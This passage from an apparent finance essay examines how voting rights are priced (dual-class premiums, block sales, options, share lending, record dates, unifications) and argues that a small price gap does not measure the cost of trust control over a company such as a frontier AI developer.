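Bigelli and Croci argue that a right to vote can never be worth less than zero, because a shareholder who doesn't want it can ignore it. They conclude that a negative premium must come from something other than the vote. An earlier version of their paper cites work by Nenova, Neumann and Ødegaard in which the average premium for an entire country was negative.

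Neumann traced the discount on high-vote shares in Denmark to liquidity. Controlling families rarely sell these shares, so few change hands, and an investor who wants to sell quickly may have to accept a lower price. If the votes add 2% to the value of a share but buyers demand a 3% discount because it is hard to resell, the high-vote share will trade at 102 × 0.97 = 98.9 when the low-vote share trades at 100. The measured premium is then −1.1%, although investors value the votes at 2%.

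Thin trading affects American premiums as well. Cox and Roden note that in Zingales's sample the high-vote shares had less than half the trading volume of the low-vote shares. Some researchers control for this by including relative trading volume in their regressions, but the simple averages in the first table are unadjusted and may therefore understate what Americans pay for a vote.

Ødegaard attributes Norway's price gap to legal limits on foreign ownership of voting shares. Foreign investors who wanted to own a Norwegian company had to compete for its non-voting shares, and their demand could push the price above that of the voting shares. Both classes paid the same dividends, so the gap reflected who could buy each class.

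Takeover rules can remove the reason to pay for a vote, so that these other influences determine whether the premium is positive or negative. Danish law requires a bidder who offers a given percentage above the market price for high-vote shares to offer the same percentage for low-vote shares. A 2001 reform in Brazil required companies that wanted their non-voting shares traded to give those shares one of three benefits: a priority dividend, a dividend 10% larger than the voting shares receive, or the right to sell in a takeover for at least 80% of the price paid for the controlling block. In one sample, 46 of 106 companies chose the takeover right, and their premiums tended to be lower and even negative. Equal treatment in a takeover can reduce the premium to zero, but a discount on voting shares needs another cause, such as a larger dividend or easier trading for the other class.

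In the model by Levit and colleagues, the votes themselves can make a share less attractive to a large investor, which challenges Bigelli and Croci's starting point. A negative premium is therefore not always a measurement error. In Denmark, Norway and Brazil, though, researchers have found explanations for negative premiums that don't require the model.

### Rules, competition and public opinion

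In Canada, the Toronto Stock Exchange began in 1987 to require listed companies with two share classes to have coattail provisions, which give both classes equal treatment in a takeover. The voting premium rose from 4.2% in 1981–1986 to 6.4% in 1988–1992, according to Smith and Amoako-Adu's figures, as reported by Leduc. Under the takeover theory, it should have fallen.

The comparison doesn't prove that coattails are worthless. The requirement was not retroactive, so the later average may include companies without coattails. The provisions also varied, and the premium may have risen for unrelated reasons.

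Better disclosure also seems to reduce premiums, probably because controllers then find it harder to take private benefits unnoticed. Leduc cites a 2013 study by Hong, who found that voting premiums fell by 8% on average among companies that had to adopt international accounting standards, compared with companies that did not. The effect was stronger in countries with good legal enforcement. A listing in the United States may have a similar effect. Adams and Ferreira describe Doidge's finding that foreign companies also listed there have lower voting premiums than those that are not. They caution that this could be because the listing restrains controllers, or because controllers with little to hide are more willing to list there.

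Competition between companies can limit private benefits too. A controller who overpays a family supplier will lose customers to rivals with lower costs. Competition also leaves less profit to divert. Guadalupe and Pérez-González found that stronger competition lowered the voting premium in their international sample of companies with two share classes. Adams and Ferreira report that competition, public opinion and taxes all reduced what buyers paid for control in sales of controlling blocks.

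Public debate can move the premium in either direction. Newspaper scrutiny may discourage controllers from taking private benefits, which would lower the premium. But criticism of unequal voting may lead investors to avoid low-vote shares, which would lower the price of those shares and widen the gap even if controllers behaved as before. Such criticism has increased in the United States. Kim and colleagues note that investors blamed Meta's share structure when its market value fell in 2022, and that shareholder proposals on the issue between 2021 and 2023 ran at nearly three times their annual average over the previous decade. A rise in the premium during such a period would therefore be poor evidence that private benefits had grown.

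### Changes over time

Premiums in Italy fell from about 80% in Zingales's study to about 20% in 1999–2008, or 36% after correcting for dividends. Italy was also the main contributor to the decline in the European Union, where the average value of control-block votes fell from 4.48% of market capitalization in 2003 to 2.88% in 2007. In most other EU markets, the value declined much more slowly or stayed about the same.

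Leduc used Nenova's approach to study 61 Canadian companies from 1998 to 2014. Control-block votes were worth an average of 1.3% of company value. The yearly average reached 2.7% in 2002 and then fell to less than 1% from 2010 to 2014. The value tended to rise during recessions and periods of uncertainty, and it was lower in family-controlled companies. The family result fits the control-contest theory if those families had secure majorities.

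These declines may partly reflect changes in which companies remain in the samples. Adams and Ferreira cite evidence that the fraction of listed European companies with two share classes is shrinking. A company that combines its two classes into one drops out of the data, so the average premium can change even if the premium at every remaining company stays the same.

The United States shows no comparable decline. Lease and colleagues found a premium of 5.4% for 1940–1978, and the newest estimate, published by Kim and colleagues in August 2026 with data to 2022, is 5.1%. Kim and colleagues used the adjusted formula on 1,182 yearly observations and left out shares priced below $5 because small price movements can distort their premiums. They found that premiums varied from year to year, with no significant trend between 1980 and 2022.

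The premium rises as a company ages. In the earlier paper, Kim and Michaely found that premiums were about 3.3 percentage points higher at companies that had been listed for at least 12 years than at younger ones. Premiums were also higher at companies with slower sales growth. The 2026 paper divides companies into four equal-sized groups by age. Premiums were 3.4 points higher in the second-oldest group than in the youngest, and 5.4 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest.

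Those figures compare different companies, so the older ones might always have had expensive votes. When Kim and colleagues compared each company with itself at different ages, the increases were larger, at 4.8 points for the third age quartile and 9.6 points for the oldest. Because a company grows a year older with each calendar year, separating the effects of age and calendar time requires an extra assumption. They assumed that the premium had no trend over calendar time apart from the effect of age, which is consistent with the lack of a trend in their data. They also controlled for company size, trading volume and an index of how likely small shareholders' votes are to be pivotal.

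Kim and colleagues conclude that private benefits grow as a founder becomes more entrenched. Other explanations remain possible. An aging founder may be closer to selling or to leaving the shares to heirs who disagree, and either prospect makes a control contest more likely. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of a contest, liquidity and disagreement among shareholders all affect the premium. Levit, one of the colleagues, also helped develop the model in which a high premium need not indicate large private benefits.

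Whatever the cause, the 5.1% average combines companies of very different ages. A newly listed frontier AI developer belongs in the youngest group, where votes are cheapest. A narrow price gap between its share classes in the first few years would be normal, and a poor guide to what investors will pay for its votes a decade or two later.

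## Other market prices for votes: block sales, options, share lending and unifications

Votes also have a price outside the trading of high-vote and low-vote shares. Investors buy controlling blocks, borrow shares for a few days around the date that determines who may vote, and sometimes accept payment for giving up extra votes. Prices range from about 0.02% of a share's price to well over half of a company's value, because some buyers get votes for only a few days and others get control of the company.

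### Sales of controlling blocks

The buyer of a controlling block negotiates a price with the seller, while everyone else trades at the market price. In a 1989 study of American companies, Barclay and Holderness compared these prices. They reasoned that if every share brought its owner the same benefits, a large block would sell at the market price, so a buyer who pays more must expect private benefits of control. They used the post-announcement market price, which already reflects what small shareholders expect from the new owner.

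*A Survey of Blockholders and Corporate Control* (Holderness, 2003) reports an average block premium of 20% and a median of 16%. The premium was higher for larger blocks and for companies that had been doing well. About a fifth of the blocks sold at a discount. This tended to happen when a company had been doing badly, because owning a large block can then bring more work and lawsuits than rewards. Two later American studies found average premiums of 9.2% and 13.6%.

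Extra salary explains little of this. Holderness and a colleague found that executives who owned a majority of their company's stock, an average investment of $66 million, earned only $23,000 to $34,000 a year more than executives of similar companies with scattered shareholders. Holderness also notes that private benefits need not hurt anyone. A corporate buyer may want a block because the two businesses can save money by working together, and the other shareholders may gain from that too.

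The price of a controlling block differs from the price of a small holder's vote. Suppose a company has 100 shares with cash-flow rights worth 1.00 each, control brings private benefits of 10, and one investor controls the company with 40 shares. Buying those shares transfers control immediately, so a buyer would pay up to 40 + 10 = 50 for them, or 1.25 a share, a block premium of 25%. The other 60 shares still trade at 1.00 even if they carry votes, because the buyer doesn't need them. A small holder's vote is worth only the chance of a payment in a future control contest.

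If 20 shares had been enough for control, the same private benefits would have justified a price of 1.50 a share, a block premium of 50%. To compare blocks of different sizes, economists multiply the premium by the block's fraction of all the shares, which here gives 10% of the company's equity in both cases.

Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this measure to 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of equity on average, with country averages from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. Their working paper (2002) illustrates the calculation with a January 1999 sale in which the Ofer brothers' investment company bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family. The buyers paid 508 shekels a share, and the market price after the announcement was 363. The block premium was 40%, so control was worth 0.53 × 40% = 21% of the company's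 equity.

The working paper covers 412 sales, and its average is also 14% when countries are weighted equally, but 10% when sales are. The country figures are in the same units as the control-block values Nenova derived from the prices of traded share classes.

| Country | Value of control from block sales | Nenova's value from share-class prices |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| France | 1.7% | 28.1% |
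| United States | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Australia | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Germany | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| South Korea | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| Mexico | 34.5% | 36.4% |
| Italy | 36.9% | 29.4% |
| Brazil | 65.0% | 23.2% |

Block sales and dual-class share prices give very similar estimates for the United States, Germany and Mexico. Dyck and Zingales attribute part of the difference in other countries to the unusual companies in Nenova's sample. In Australia and France, no more than about 2% of listed companies had two share classes with usable prices. Her estimates tend to exceed theirs where such companies are rare, perhaps because only owners with a lot to protect create a second class there. Small samples are another likely cause. The French block-sale estimate comes from five sales and the Brazilian one from eleven, whose premiums ranged from 6% to 299% of equity.

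British takeover rules require anyone who acquires 30% or more of a company to offer the other shareholders the same terms, which eliminates the difference between the block price and the market price. For Britain, Dyck and Zingales therefore used only blocks below 30%, which may not give their owners full control. Across all countries, majority blocks sold for an extra 9.6% of equity.

The price of a block also depends on bargaining. Suppose the seller of a 40-share block enjoys private benefits of 6 and the buyer expects 10. The buyer will also run the company better, which raises the market price per share from 0.95 to 1.00. The block is worth 38 + 6 = 44 to the seller and 40 + 10 = 50 to the buyer. If the seller gets two thirds of the difference, the price is 48, a premium of 8 over the block's later market value. This premium is less than the average of the two owners' private benefits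 weighted by their bargaining power, about 8.7, because the later market price includes an improvement that the buyer only partly paid for.

Dyck and Zingales estimated that sellers get about two thirds of the gain. Correcting for this gain raises their American figure from 1.8% to 3.5% of equity, which is still low. This low figure supports the argument for trust control better than a small voting premium does, because these buyers were paying for control itself rather than for a remote chance to sell a vote.

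Buyers could also have overpaid, in which case the premium would reflect their mistakes. Dyck and Zingales checked 125 publicly traded acquirers. The acquirers' shares rose by an average of 0.5% around the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought they overpaid. Foreign buyers tended to pay more when they came from countries with weaker shareholder protection than the target's. That makes sense if such buyers are more willing, or better able, to extract private benefits.

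Dyck and Zingales compared the restraints on private benefits and found that newspaper circulation and tax compliance appeared to matter more than legal protection for shareholders. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* likens the tax authority to a minority shareholder, since both want to know a company's true profits. But the authority has reason to sue even when a case costs more than it recovers, because the example deters other companies. Private benefits may have shrunk since the 1990s. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) found a significant decline from 1999 to 2007.

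### Shares built from options

An investor can reproduce a share's cash flows, but not its votes, by buying a call option (the right to buy the share at a fixed price), selling a put option (the right to sell it) with the same fixed price and expiry date, and buying a safe bond. *The Market Value of Corporate Votes* (Kalay, Karakaş and Pant, 2014) uses this relationship, known as put–call parity, to estimate what the votes are worth.

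Suppose a share costs 100 and will pay no dividend in the next three months. Options with a fixed price of 100 expire at the end of that period, and holders can't exercise them earlier. The investor:

- buys a call for 4.50
- sells a put for 3.71
- buys a bond for 99.01 that will pay 100 in three months

The package costs 4.50 − 3.71 + 99.01 = 99.80. If the share price rises to 110, the call is worth 10, the put is worthless and the bond pays 100, for a total of 110. If it falls to 90, the call is worthless and the investor has to use the bond's 100 to buy a share worth 90 from the holder of the put. The package also matches the share at any other final price. The real share costs 0.20 more, so the votes are worth 0.2% of its price for three months, or 0.8% a year. With real data, researchers also have to allow for dividends and for options that holders can exercise early.

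Kalay, Karakas and Pant (2011) estimated that votes were worth an average of 1.58% of the share price a year in American data for 1996 to 2007, according to a summary of an earlier version of their paper. Levit and colleagues reviewed five option studies, whose estimates average 0.20% and do not exceed 0.37%. These lower figures appear to cover only the options' short lives, while the 1.58% extends the same kind of estimate to a full year.

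Kalay and colleagues found that votes were worth more when there was more to decide. Their value rose around special meetings, meetings about mergers or takeover defenses, and meetings where the vote turned out to be close. It also rose around mergers and acquisitions and when hedge funds were pressing a company to change. These results are consistent with both the takeover theory and the newer theory that investors pay to influence ordinary decisions.

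The method can be used for far more companies than the few that list two share classes, because many companies with a single class have traded options. But it measures a small difference between large numbers, and all five studies found negative values for some companies. The difference can also come from trading costs. If a share costs more than the package, a trader could borrow the share, sell it and buy the package, but the profit disappears if borrowing is expensive. Kalay and colleagues argue that the value of the vote is an important part of the borrowing cost.

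Karakas and Mohseni (2021), in *Staggered Boards and the Value of Voting Rights*, used the method to study staggered boards, where only some of the directors face election each year. Votes cost more at companies with such boards, and court rulings that made the boards a weaker defense lowered the price. They conclude that protected managers take more private benefits. Protecting a trust's control would not necessarily make votes expensive too, because a staggered board only delays outsiders who want to replace the directors, whereas a trust's permanent right to elect most of them leaves outsiders little reason to collect votes.

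### Borrowed votes

Before each shareholder meeting, a company sets a record date, and only investors who own shares on that day can vote. Someone who borrows shares over the record date gets the votes but must later return the shares and pass on any dividends. The lender keeps the gains and losses from changes in the share price. The extra fee for borrowing over that date is therefore the price of the vote alone.

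Christoffersen and co-authors found in 2007 that the price of borrowing votes through share lending was negligible. The average across the three lending studies in Levit and colleagues' review is 0.02% of the share price. At that rate, borrowing 5% of the votes in a $10 billion company for one meeting would cost $100,000. If control of the same company were worth 14% of equity, the average Dyck and Zingales found, a buyer would pay $1.4 billion for it on top of the market value of the shares.

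Votes are so cheap to borrow partly because lenders compete and small shareholders lose nothing by accepting a tiny fee. The owner of a controlling block has more bargaining power, because a buyer can't get control without that block. A borrower also gets much less than a block buyer. Borrowed votes may help to defeat a proposal or elect a director at one meeting, but someone else can borrow the shares for the next, so they don't secure the years of private benefits that a controlling block can provide.

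Investors may still value owning shares with votes despite the low fee. In an extension of Levit and colleagues' model, shares with votes can trade at a premium even though votes trade separately at a price of zero. This happens when a large investor can't borrow enough votes to get the desired result, so has to buy shares and pays more for the ones with votes.

### Prices after the record date

An investor who buys a share after the record date can't vote at the coming meeting but can vote at every later one. If nothing else changes, the fall in the share price after the record date measures the value of one meeting's vote when it comes with the share. *The Price of a Marginal Vote*, a seminar paper on such price changes, reports an average fall of 0.09%, and a fall of 0.66% when shareholders had put forward a proposal.

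Fos and Holderness (2023), in *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, found that companies revealed the record date only afterwards 91% of the time, so most buyers can't tell whether a share still comes with a vote. The average price fall may therefore understate what informed investors would pay for a vote. Some investors do learn the date in time, and Fos and Holderness (2021), whose data cover more than 100,000 record dates, report that sophisticated investors often learn it before ordinary ones.

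An earlier abstract of the same work, *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, puts the larger price falls around controversial votes at more than 0.50%. It also notes that managers are more likely to announce the record date in advance for these votes, so better information may explain part of the larger falls. Investors then have both a stronger reason to want the vote and a better chance to buy it in time. Estimates also vary between studies, as Levit and colleagues found only two studies of record-date prices, whose averages were 0.09% and 1.40%.

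### Compensation for giving up extra votes

In a unification, every share gets the same voting power, and holders of high-vote shares often ask for compensation for the extra votes they give up. Hauser and Lauterbach studied 67 unifications in Israel and found that most of these holders received additional shares. The median price for 1% of a company's votes was about 0.1% of its equity.

Suppose a company has 20 high-vote shares with one vote each and 80 low-vote shares with a fifth of a vote each. The high-vote holders own 20% of the capital and have 55.6% of the votes. At the median price, they would receive about 4.2 new shares in the unification and end up with 23.2% of both capital and votes. They would give up 32.3% of the votes for an extra 3.2% of the capital. The new shares would dilute the low-vote holders, whose part of the capital would fall from 80% to 76.8%.

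At that rate, half of all the votes would cost 5% of equity. Dyck and Zingales found that control was worth far more, an average of 27% of equity, in nine Israeli block sales, but a unification need not transfer control. A family whose share of the votes falls from 80% to 60% still controls the company. Hauser and Lauterbach found that votes cost more when the majority holders lost a larger percentage of them, as one would expect if the last votes needed for control are the most valuable.

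The price was lower where institutions such as investment funds owned more of the stock, presumably because they bargained harder than scattered small shareholders could. Majority holders may also choose to unify when their extra votes have become less useful to them. Holders who value control most would then never appear in the sample, and the median would understate the price they would require.

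### Why the prices differ

| Method | Typical value | What the price buys |
|---|---|---|
| Block sales | 14% of the company's equity across 39 countries; about 2% in the United States | Control for as long as the buyer keeps the block |
| Israeli unifications | 0.1% of equity for each 1% of the votes | The permanent surrender of some of the majority holders' votes |
| Prices of traded share classes | Median of 13.6% of the share price across 23 studies; about 5% in the United States | All future votes on a small holding |
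| Options | 0.2% of the share price over the option's life; 1.58% a year in one American study | A small holder's votes until the options expire |
| Price fall after the record date | 0.09% of the share price; 0.66% with a shareholder proposal | One meeting's vote, bought with the share |
| Share lending | 0.02% of the share price | One meeting's vote, without the risk of owning the share |

Levit and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the length of time each method covers. A buyer of a high-vote share pays for every future vote, while the last three methods cover a year or less. If a share brings one vote a year forever and investors discount the value of those votes at 8%, the lending price of 0.02% becomes 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25% of the share price, and the average fall after the record date becomes about 1.1%. Both are still below the usual American voting premium of about 5%,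 but the larger falls around contested votes suggest that a few important meetings could account for much of that premium.

The same calculation converts the option estimate of 1.58% a year to about 20%, four times the American voting premium. Trading costs may inflate the option estimate, and the companies also differ. Many companies with traded options have a single share class and no controlling owner, so outsiders have a better chance of winning control of them than of companies with two share classes.

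The price of votes also depends on how many are sold together. Market prices reflect only the value of one additional vote, while the price of a block reflects the value of all the votes in it. Levit and colleagues note that in takeovers of companies with two share classes, bidders paid an average of 42% more for high-vote shares than for low-vote shares, compared with an average gap of 23% in ordinary trading. They caution that the samples differ, but the larger gap in takeovers fits their model.

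If a trust never sells its right to elect directors, that right has no block-sale price, and nobody can borrow it for a meeting. Prices of options on the company's ordinary shares would measure only the value of the votes those shares carry. Of the events in the table, only a negotiated surrender, as in the Israeli unifications, could put a price on the trust's power, and a trust that takes its purpose seriously might refuse any offer.

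## Why a small price gap does not measure the cost of control

Voting and non-voting shares are claims on the same company. If its controller gives up profits, both prices fall, and the gap between them may not change. The gap therefore does not measure the cost of giving up control, although it is used that way in the argument for trust control.

### A shared loss cancels out

Let C be the value of one share's cash-flow rights under one share, one vote. Let d be the fraction of that value that shareholders lose because of the way the controller runs the company, and V the value of the votes on a voting share. Then:

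PH = (1 − d)·C + V

PL = (1 − d)·C

PH − PL = V

The loss cancels out when we subtract one price from the other. It remains only in the denominator of the voting premium, V / [(1 − d)·C], where it raises the premium slightly. If C is 100 and V is 2, the premium is 2% when shareholders lose nothing and 2.9% when they lose 30% of their cash flows.

In the control-contest theory, V is the chance of a contest multiplied by the extra payment each voting share would then receive. The loss d, called the governance discount, is how much lower the price of every share class is than it would be if the company had one share, one vote, before adding any value for votes. The size of d depends on what the controller does with the company's money, whether or not a contest happens.

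Suppose a company could pay its shareholders 100 a year forever, and investors require a return of 10%. The company is worth 100 / 0.10 = 1,000. A controller whom nobody can remove gives up 15 a year of that for its own purposes, so shareholders expect 85 and the company is worth 850. No bidder will ever pay extra for a vote, so the voting premium is zero, while the governance discount is 15%. The premium would still be zero if the controller gave up 50 a year, or nothing, so a premium of zero is not evidence that the cost of control is either high or low.

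Adams and Ferreira describe Doidge's finding that when foreign companies with two share classes also listed in the United States, both classes gained, and the low-vote shares gained more. Suppose the low-vote price rises from 100 to 112 and the high-vote price from 110 to 118. The gap narrows from 10 to 6, although every shareholder has gained at least 8 per share.

A rule can even close the price gap while keeping share prices low. Burkart and Lee (2008) show in their published survey, *One Share - One Vote*, that coattail provisions, which require equal treatment in a takeover, make control more expensive to buy. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1.00 each, and its controller owns 30 of them and gets private benefits of 6. The controller won't sell the block for less than 36, or 1.20 a share. A buyer who would raise the value of every share to 1.10 and get private benefits of 5 could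 pay up to 33 + 5 = 38 for the block, so the sale would go ahead and the other shareholders would gain 0.10 a share. With a coattail provision, the buyer would have to offer 1.20 for all 100 shares, or 120, but the company would be worth only 110 + 5 = 115 to the buyer, so the sale would fail and the shares would stay at 1.00.

The evidence on how coattails affect premiums is mixed. Burkart and Lee cite a study by Allaire in which premiums in Toronto fell drastically after the exchange introduced coattails, but the figures in Leduc's thesis show an increase.

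### A large premium with a small loss

The price gap can also be large when control costs shareholders almost nothing. Suppose the controller of the company worth 1,000 takes only 1 a year from shareholders. The governance discount is 1%, and each of the company's 100 shares has cash-flow rights worth 9.90. Only five of the shares carry votes, and investors are sure that two rivals, who each value control at 10, are about to compete for them. The rivals will bid up to 10 / 5 = 2.00 extra for each voting share, so its price rises to 11.90, a premium of 20%.

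Stout's *Price Differentials Between Voting and Nonvoting Stock* describes an extreme case, in which the US Tax Court valued a minority holding of voting shares in the Simplot company. The court put the value of control at 3% of the whole business and assigned it to the voting shares. Because there were so few of them, each received a 6,000% premium over a non-voting share. These figures imply that only about one share in 2,000 carried a vote. The premium was the court's estimate for tax purposes, which an appeals court later reversed, and no investor paid that price.

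### The effective cost of equity

Investors who buy the example company at 850 receive 85 a year, still a 10% return. The last step of the argument for trust control is that investors who lose little have no reason to demand a higher return. These investors don't demand one even though the controller gives up 15% of the profits, because they paid less for their shares and the seller bore the cost.

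If the company's owners sell a tenth of it, they raise 85. In return they give up a tenth of the 100 a year that the company could have paid, or 10. Their effective cost of equity is 10 / 85, about 11.8%. In general:

effective cost of equity = k / (1 − d)

Here k is the return investors would require under one share, one vote, and d is the governance discount. The owners give up 10, of which 8.5 goes to the buyers and 1.5 to the controller's purposes. Founders who set up a trust to put its mission first may think that 1.5 is money well spent, but an employee with stock options may not.

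Lombardo and Pagano (2002), in *Law and Equity Markets*, model the same effect for managers who divert part of their companies' cash flow, and compare this diversion to a tax. In a small country whose stock market is fully open to foreigners, investors always earn the world rate of return, so more diversion lowers share prices rather than returns. It also raises the "shadow" cost of capital, the return a project must earn before a company can finance it.

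In the example, a project that costs 170 and earns 17 a year, or 10%, would break even under one share, one vote. If the controller takes 15% of the proceeds, shareholders get 14.45 a year, which is worth 144.5. The project would have to earn 20 a year, or 11.8%, for shareholders to break even.

Who bears the cost of control depends on when investors learn of the controller's plans. If they know when the company first sells shares, the original owners get a lower price. If the plans surprise them later, whoever holds the shares then bears the loss, and later buyers earn a normal return.

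Investors' returns can even fall as the shadow cost rises. In Lombardo and Pagano's model, this happens in countries that are partly closed to foreign investors. More diversion leads companies to sell less stock, so local investors bear less risk and accept a lower return. In a companion study, they found that risk-adjusted returns were indeed higher in countries with more efficient courts and more respect for the law. Better courts may also make companies more profitable, so this doesn't prove that diversion is the reason. Still, a normal or even low return is weak evidence that control costs nothing.

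### The dilution rule

A company that sells stock at a discount has to issue more of it. Say it needs to raise an amount K, and its shares would sell at price P without the governance discount. It would then issue K / P shares. At the discounted price it issues a larger number, N:

N = K / [(1 − d)·P]

The undiscounted number, K / P, is therefore (1 − d)·N, and the difference is:

extra shares = N − (1 − d)·N = d·N

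Suppose the example company has 100 shares, so each sells for 8.50 instead of 10. To raise 170, it has to issue 20 shares instead of 17, which leaves the new investors with 16.7% of the company instead of 14.5%. The rule applies the 15% discount to the 20 shares the company sells, which gives the three extra shares. Measured against the 17 shares it would otherwise have issued, the increase is 17.6%.

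### Three ways control can make equity dearer

The example so far has covered only lower expected payouts. Control can also reduce the share price by raising the return that investors require, either because it adds risk they can't diversify away or because fewer of them are willing to hold the shares.

An investor with hundreds of stocks can mostly ignore the chance that one controller will make a strange decision, since such surprises tend to average out, unlike losses that arrive when the whole market is falling. In a study discussed by Adams and Ferreira, Lemmon and Lins looked at 800 East Asian companies during the financial crisis of the late 1990s and found that shares did significantly worse where control was concentrated and the controller's votes far exceeded its cash-flow rights. They think controllers found it more attractive to take money from other shareholders once good investments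 had become scarce. Adams and Ferreira note that this can't have raised the cost of capital beforehand if nobody expected it. But investors who have seen it happen may want a higher return for shares that do worst in a crisis.

If the required return in the example rises from 10% to 11%, and the controller still forgoes 15 a year, the company is worth 85 / 0.11 = 773. The governance discount grows to 22.7% and the effective cost of equity rises to 12.9%, but the voting premium is still zero.

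*Agency Conflicts, Investment, and Asset Pricing* (Albuquerque and Wang, 2011) combines the effects on payouts and risk in a model of an entire economy. Weak investor protection leads controllers to invest too much, which makes returns more volatile and raises the return investors demand for bearing risk. When the model is calibrated to South Korea, perfect protection would raise the value of the stock market by 22%, which means the market is worth about 18% less than it would be with perfect protection. These figures are model calculations, and they apply to a country's laws rather than to one company's charter.

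The cost of equity can also rise because the controller's own wealth is at risk. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Love (2002), in *Investor Protection, Ownership, and the Cost of Capital*, argue that where the law protects outsiders poorly, insiders have to keep a larger stake in their own company. They bear risks that an outside investor would diversify away, so they invest too little. In data from 38 countries, the premium for bearing this risk ranged from zero to 6% and was lower where protection was better. A trust that owns no stock doesn't bear this risk, so we can learn little about it from these figures.

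The loss of willing buyers works differently. In a model by Merton (1987), in *A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information*, each investor buys only the stocks he or she knows about. If few people hold a stock, each has to own a lot of it and wants a higher return for the company-specific risk. Merton notes that institutional restrictions could have the same effect as ignorance, and a fund's refusal to buy shares in companies with unequal votes would be one. With some simplification, the result is:

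extra return = a · s² · x · (1 − q) / q

Here *a* is investors' aversion to risk, *s*² is the company-specific variance of the stock's return, *x* is the company's fraction of the total stock market, and *q* is the fraction of investors willing to hold its shares. Merton sets *a* at 2 and *s*² at 0.08. His example is a $200 million company in a $2 trillion market, with 22,500 shareholders out of 45 million investors. The extra return is slightly more than three percentage points.

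The effect is much smaller when most investors remain willing to hold the shares. For a company that makes up 1% of the market, the same formula gives 0.02 percentage points if a tenth of investors stay away and 0.16 if half do. It reaches 1.4 points only if nine tenths stay away. A well-known company can therefore lose quite a few funds without paying much more for equity.

This effect appears in the voting premium only if investors avoid the non-voting shares specifically. If they avoid the whole company because of its controller, both classes fall in price and the effect cancels out of the premium. Adams and Ferreira cite Swedish evidence that shares in companies with high expected private benefits tend to be held by investors with other connections to the company. They think such a narrow group of buyers plausibly raises the cost of capital, but that it is difficult to say by how much.

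### How control could make equity cheaper

Secure control may also increase what a company can pay, for several reasons that Burkart and Lee review. Managers who fear a takeover may favor quick profits over research that takes years to pay off. If a new owner could break the old owner's promises, employees may hesitate to learn skills that are useful only at that company, and customers may hesitate to depend on it.

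Suppose secure control raises what the example company could pay from 100 a year to 120, and the controller still forgoes 15. Shareholders receive 105 and the company is worth 1,050. The governance discount is −5%, and the effective cost of equity falls to 10% / 1.05, or 9.5%. The voting premium is again zero.

The evidence for this benefit is thin. Burkart and Lee cite one study that found research spending fell after companies adopted takeover defenses and another that found the opposite. A better test comes from American state laws that made takeovers harder from 1987 onward. Bertrand and Mullainathan, whose study Adams and Ferreira consider among the most convincing in this literature, followed manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. After a state passed such a law, wages rose by 1% for blue-collar workers and 4% for white-collar workers, but productivity and profitability fell. Protected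 managers apparently treated their staff better without earning the money back for shareholders. Those managers had no mission to pursue, however, and a trust may use its protection from takeovers differently.

Whether the cost of equity is high also depends on founders' alternatives. Founders who can't keep control may not sell shares at all, and instead turn to worse sources of money or give up good projects. For them, equity at an effective cost of 11.8% could still be the cheapest money available.

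### What a small premium can show

A defender of the argument can reply that small premiums are informative where rivals could realistically compete for control. If the premium is still small in such companies, control can't be worth much to those rivals, at least on the takeover theory that Zingales supported. Controllers of such companies probably take little from other shareholders.

The private benefits of control implied by a given voting premium depend on how likely investors think a control contest is. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1.00 each, and the 50 that carry votes trade at a 1% premium. If investors see a 50% chance of a contest, the premium implies that the losing bidder values control at 0.01 × 50 / 0.50 = 1, or 1% of the company's value. If they see a 5% chance, the same premium implies private benefits of 10% of the company's value.

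The low American block premiums also support the defense. But Adams and Ferreira suspect that the owners who take the most are the least willing to sell, because a high price for their block would show regulators and the press how much control had been worth. Such owners would be missing from the data.

Even an accurate estimate of private benefits can be far below what shareholders lose. In Burkart and Lee's model, diverting money is wasteful, and a controller with 10% of the cash-flow rights keeps diverting it until the last dollar taken yields only ten cents of private benefit. Private benefits worth 1% of the company could therefore come with a loss of almost 10%. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, likewise conclude that controllers with few cash-flow rights can cause losses ten times as large as those caused by controllers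 who own most of the cash flows. When a trust holds control, the two amounts may be unrelated, because the trustees might gain nothing personally from a decision that costs shareholders a fifth of the profits.

The defense fails once nobody can challenge the controller, because the restraint observed in contestable companies may not continue. Burkart and Lee show that a controller diverts more as a takeover becomes less likely, so private benefits may be small in those companies partly because a rival could step in. No rival can take control from a trust with a permanent right to elect most directors, so shareholders have to rely on the trust's founding documents and the people who run it.

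## How companies with unequal votes are valued

The price gap between two share classes doesn't show a loss that affects both equally, but researchers can look for one by comparing the value of the whole company with that of similar companies that have one vote per share. The results depend heavily on the company's age. Young American companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than their peers, and older ones somewhat less. A European study estimated that companies with unequal votes were worth about 20% less than their peers on average.

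### Tobin's Q and the selection problem

Most of these studies measure value with Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Replacement cost is hard to observe, so researchers usually use the asset value in the company's accounts instead. A company with assets of 100 whose shares and debt are worth 200 has a Q of 2.

If unequal votes lower Q from 2.0 to 1.8, the company is worth 10% less. The percentage discount on the shares is larger if the company has debt, because lenders are normally still repaid. With debt worth 0.5 on the same scale, the shares fall from 1.5 to 1.3, or 13%. The same difference in Q is a smaller percentage of value at a more highly valued company, so a gap of 0.2 is 10% at a Q of 2 but 5% at a Q of 4.

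Accounts leave out much of the software and know-how that companies develop themselves, which inflates the Q of research-heavy businesses. The high-vote shares often don't trade, so researchers also have to guess their price to calculate Q. Kim and colleagues assumed a 5% premium over the low-vote shares, and got similar results when they assumed equal prices.

Selection is a bigger problem. A founder whose company is in great demand can insist on keeping control, while one who badly needs money may have to accept equal votes. The high valuation would then explain the unequal votes, not the reverse. The bias can also run the other way. In the 1990s many American companies with unequal votes were family businesses, often in the media, and investors may have valued them differently for reasons unrelated to votes.

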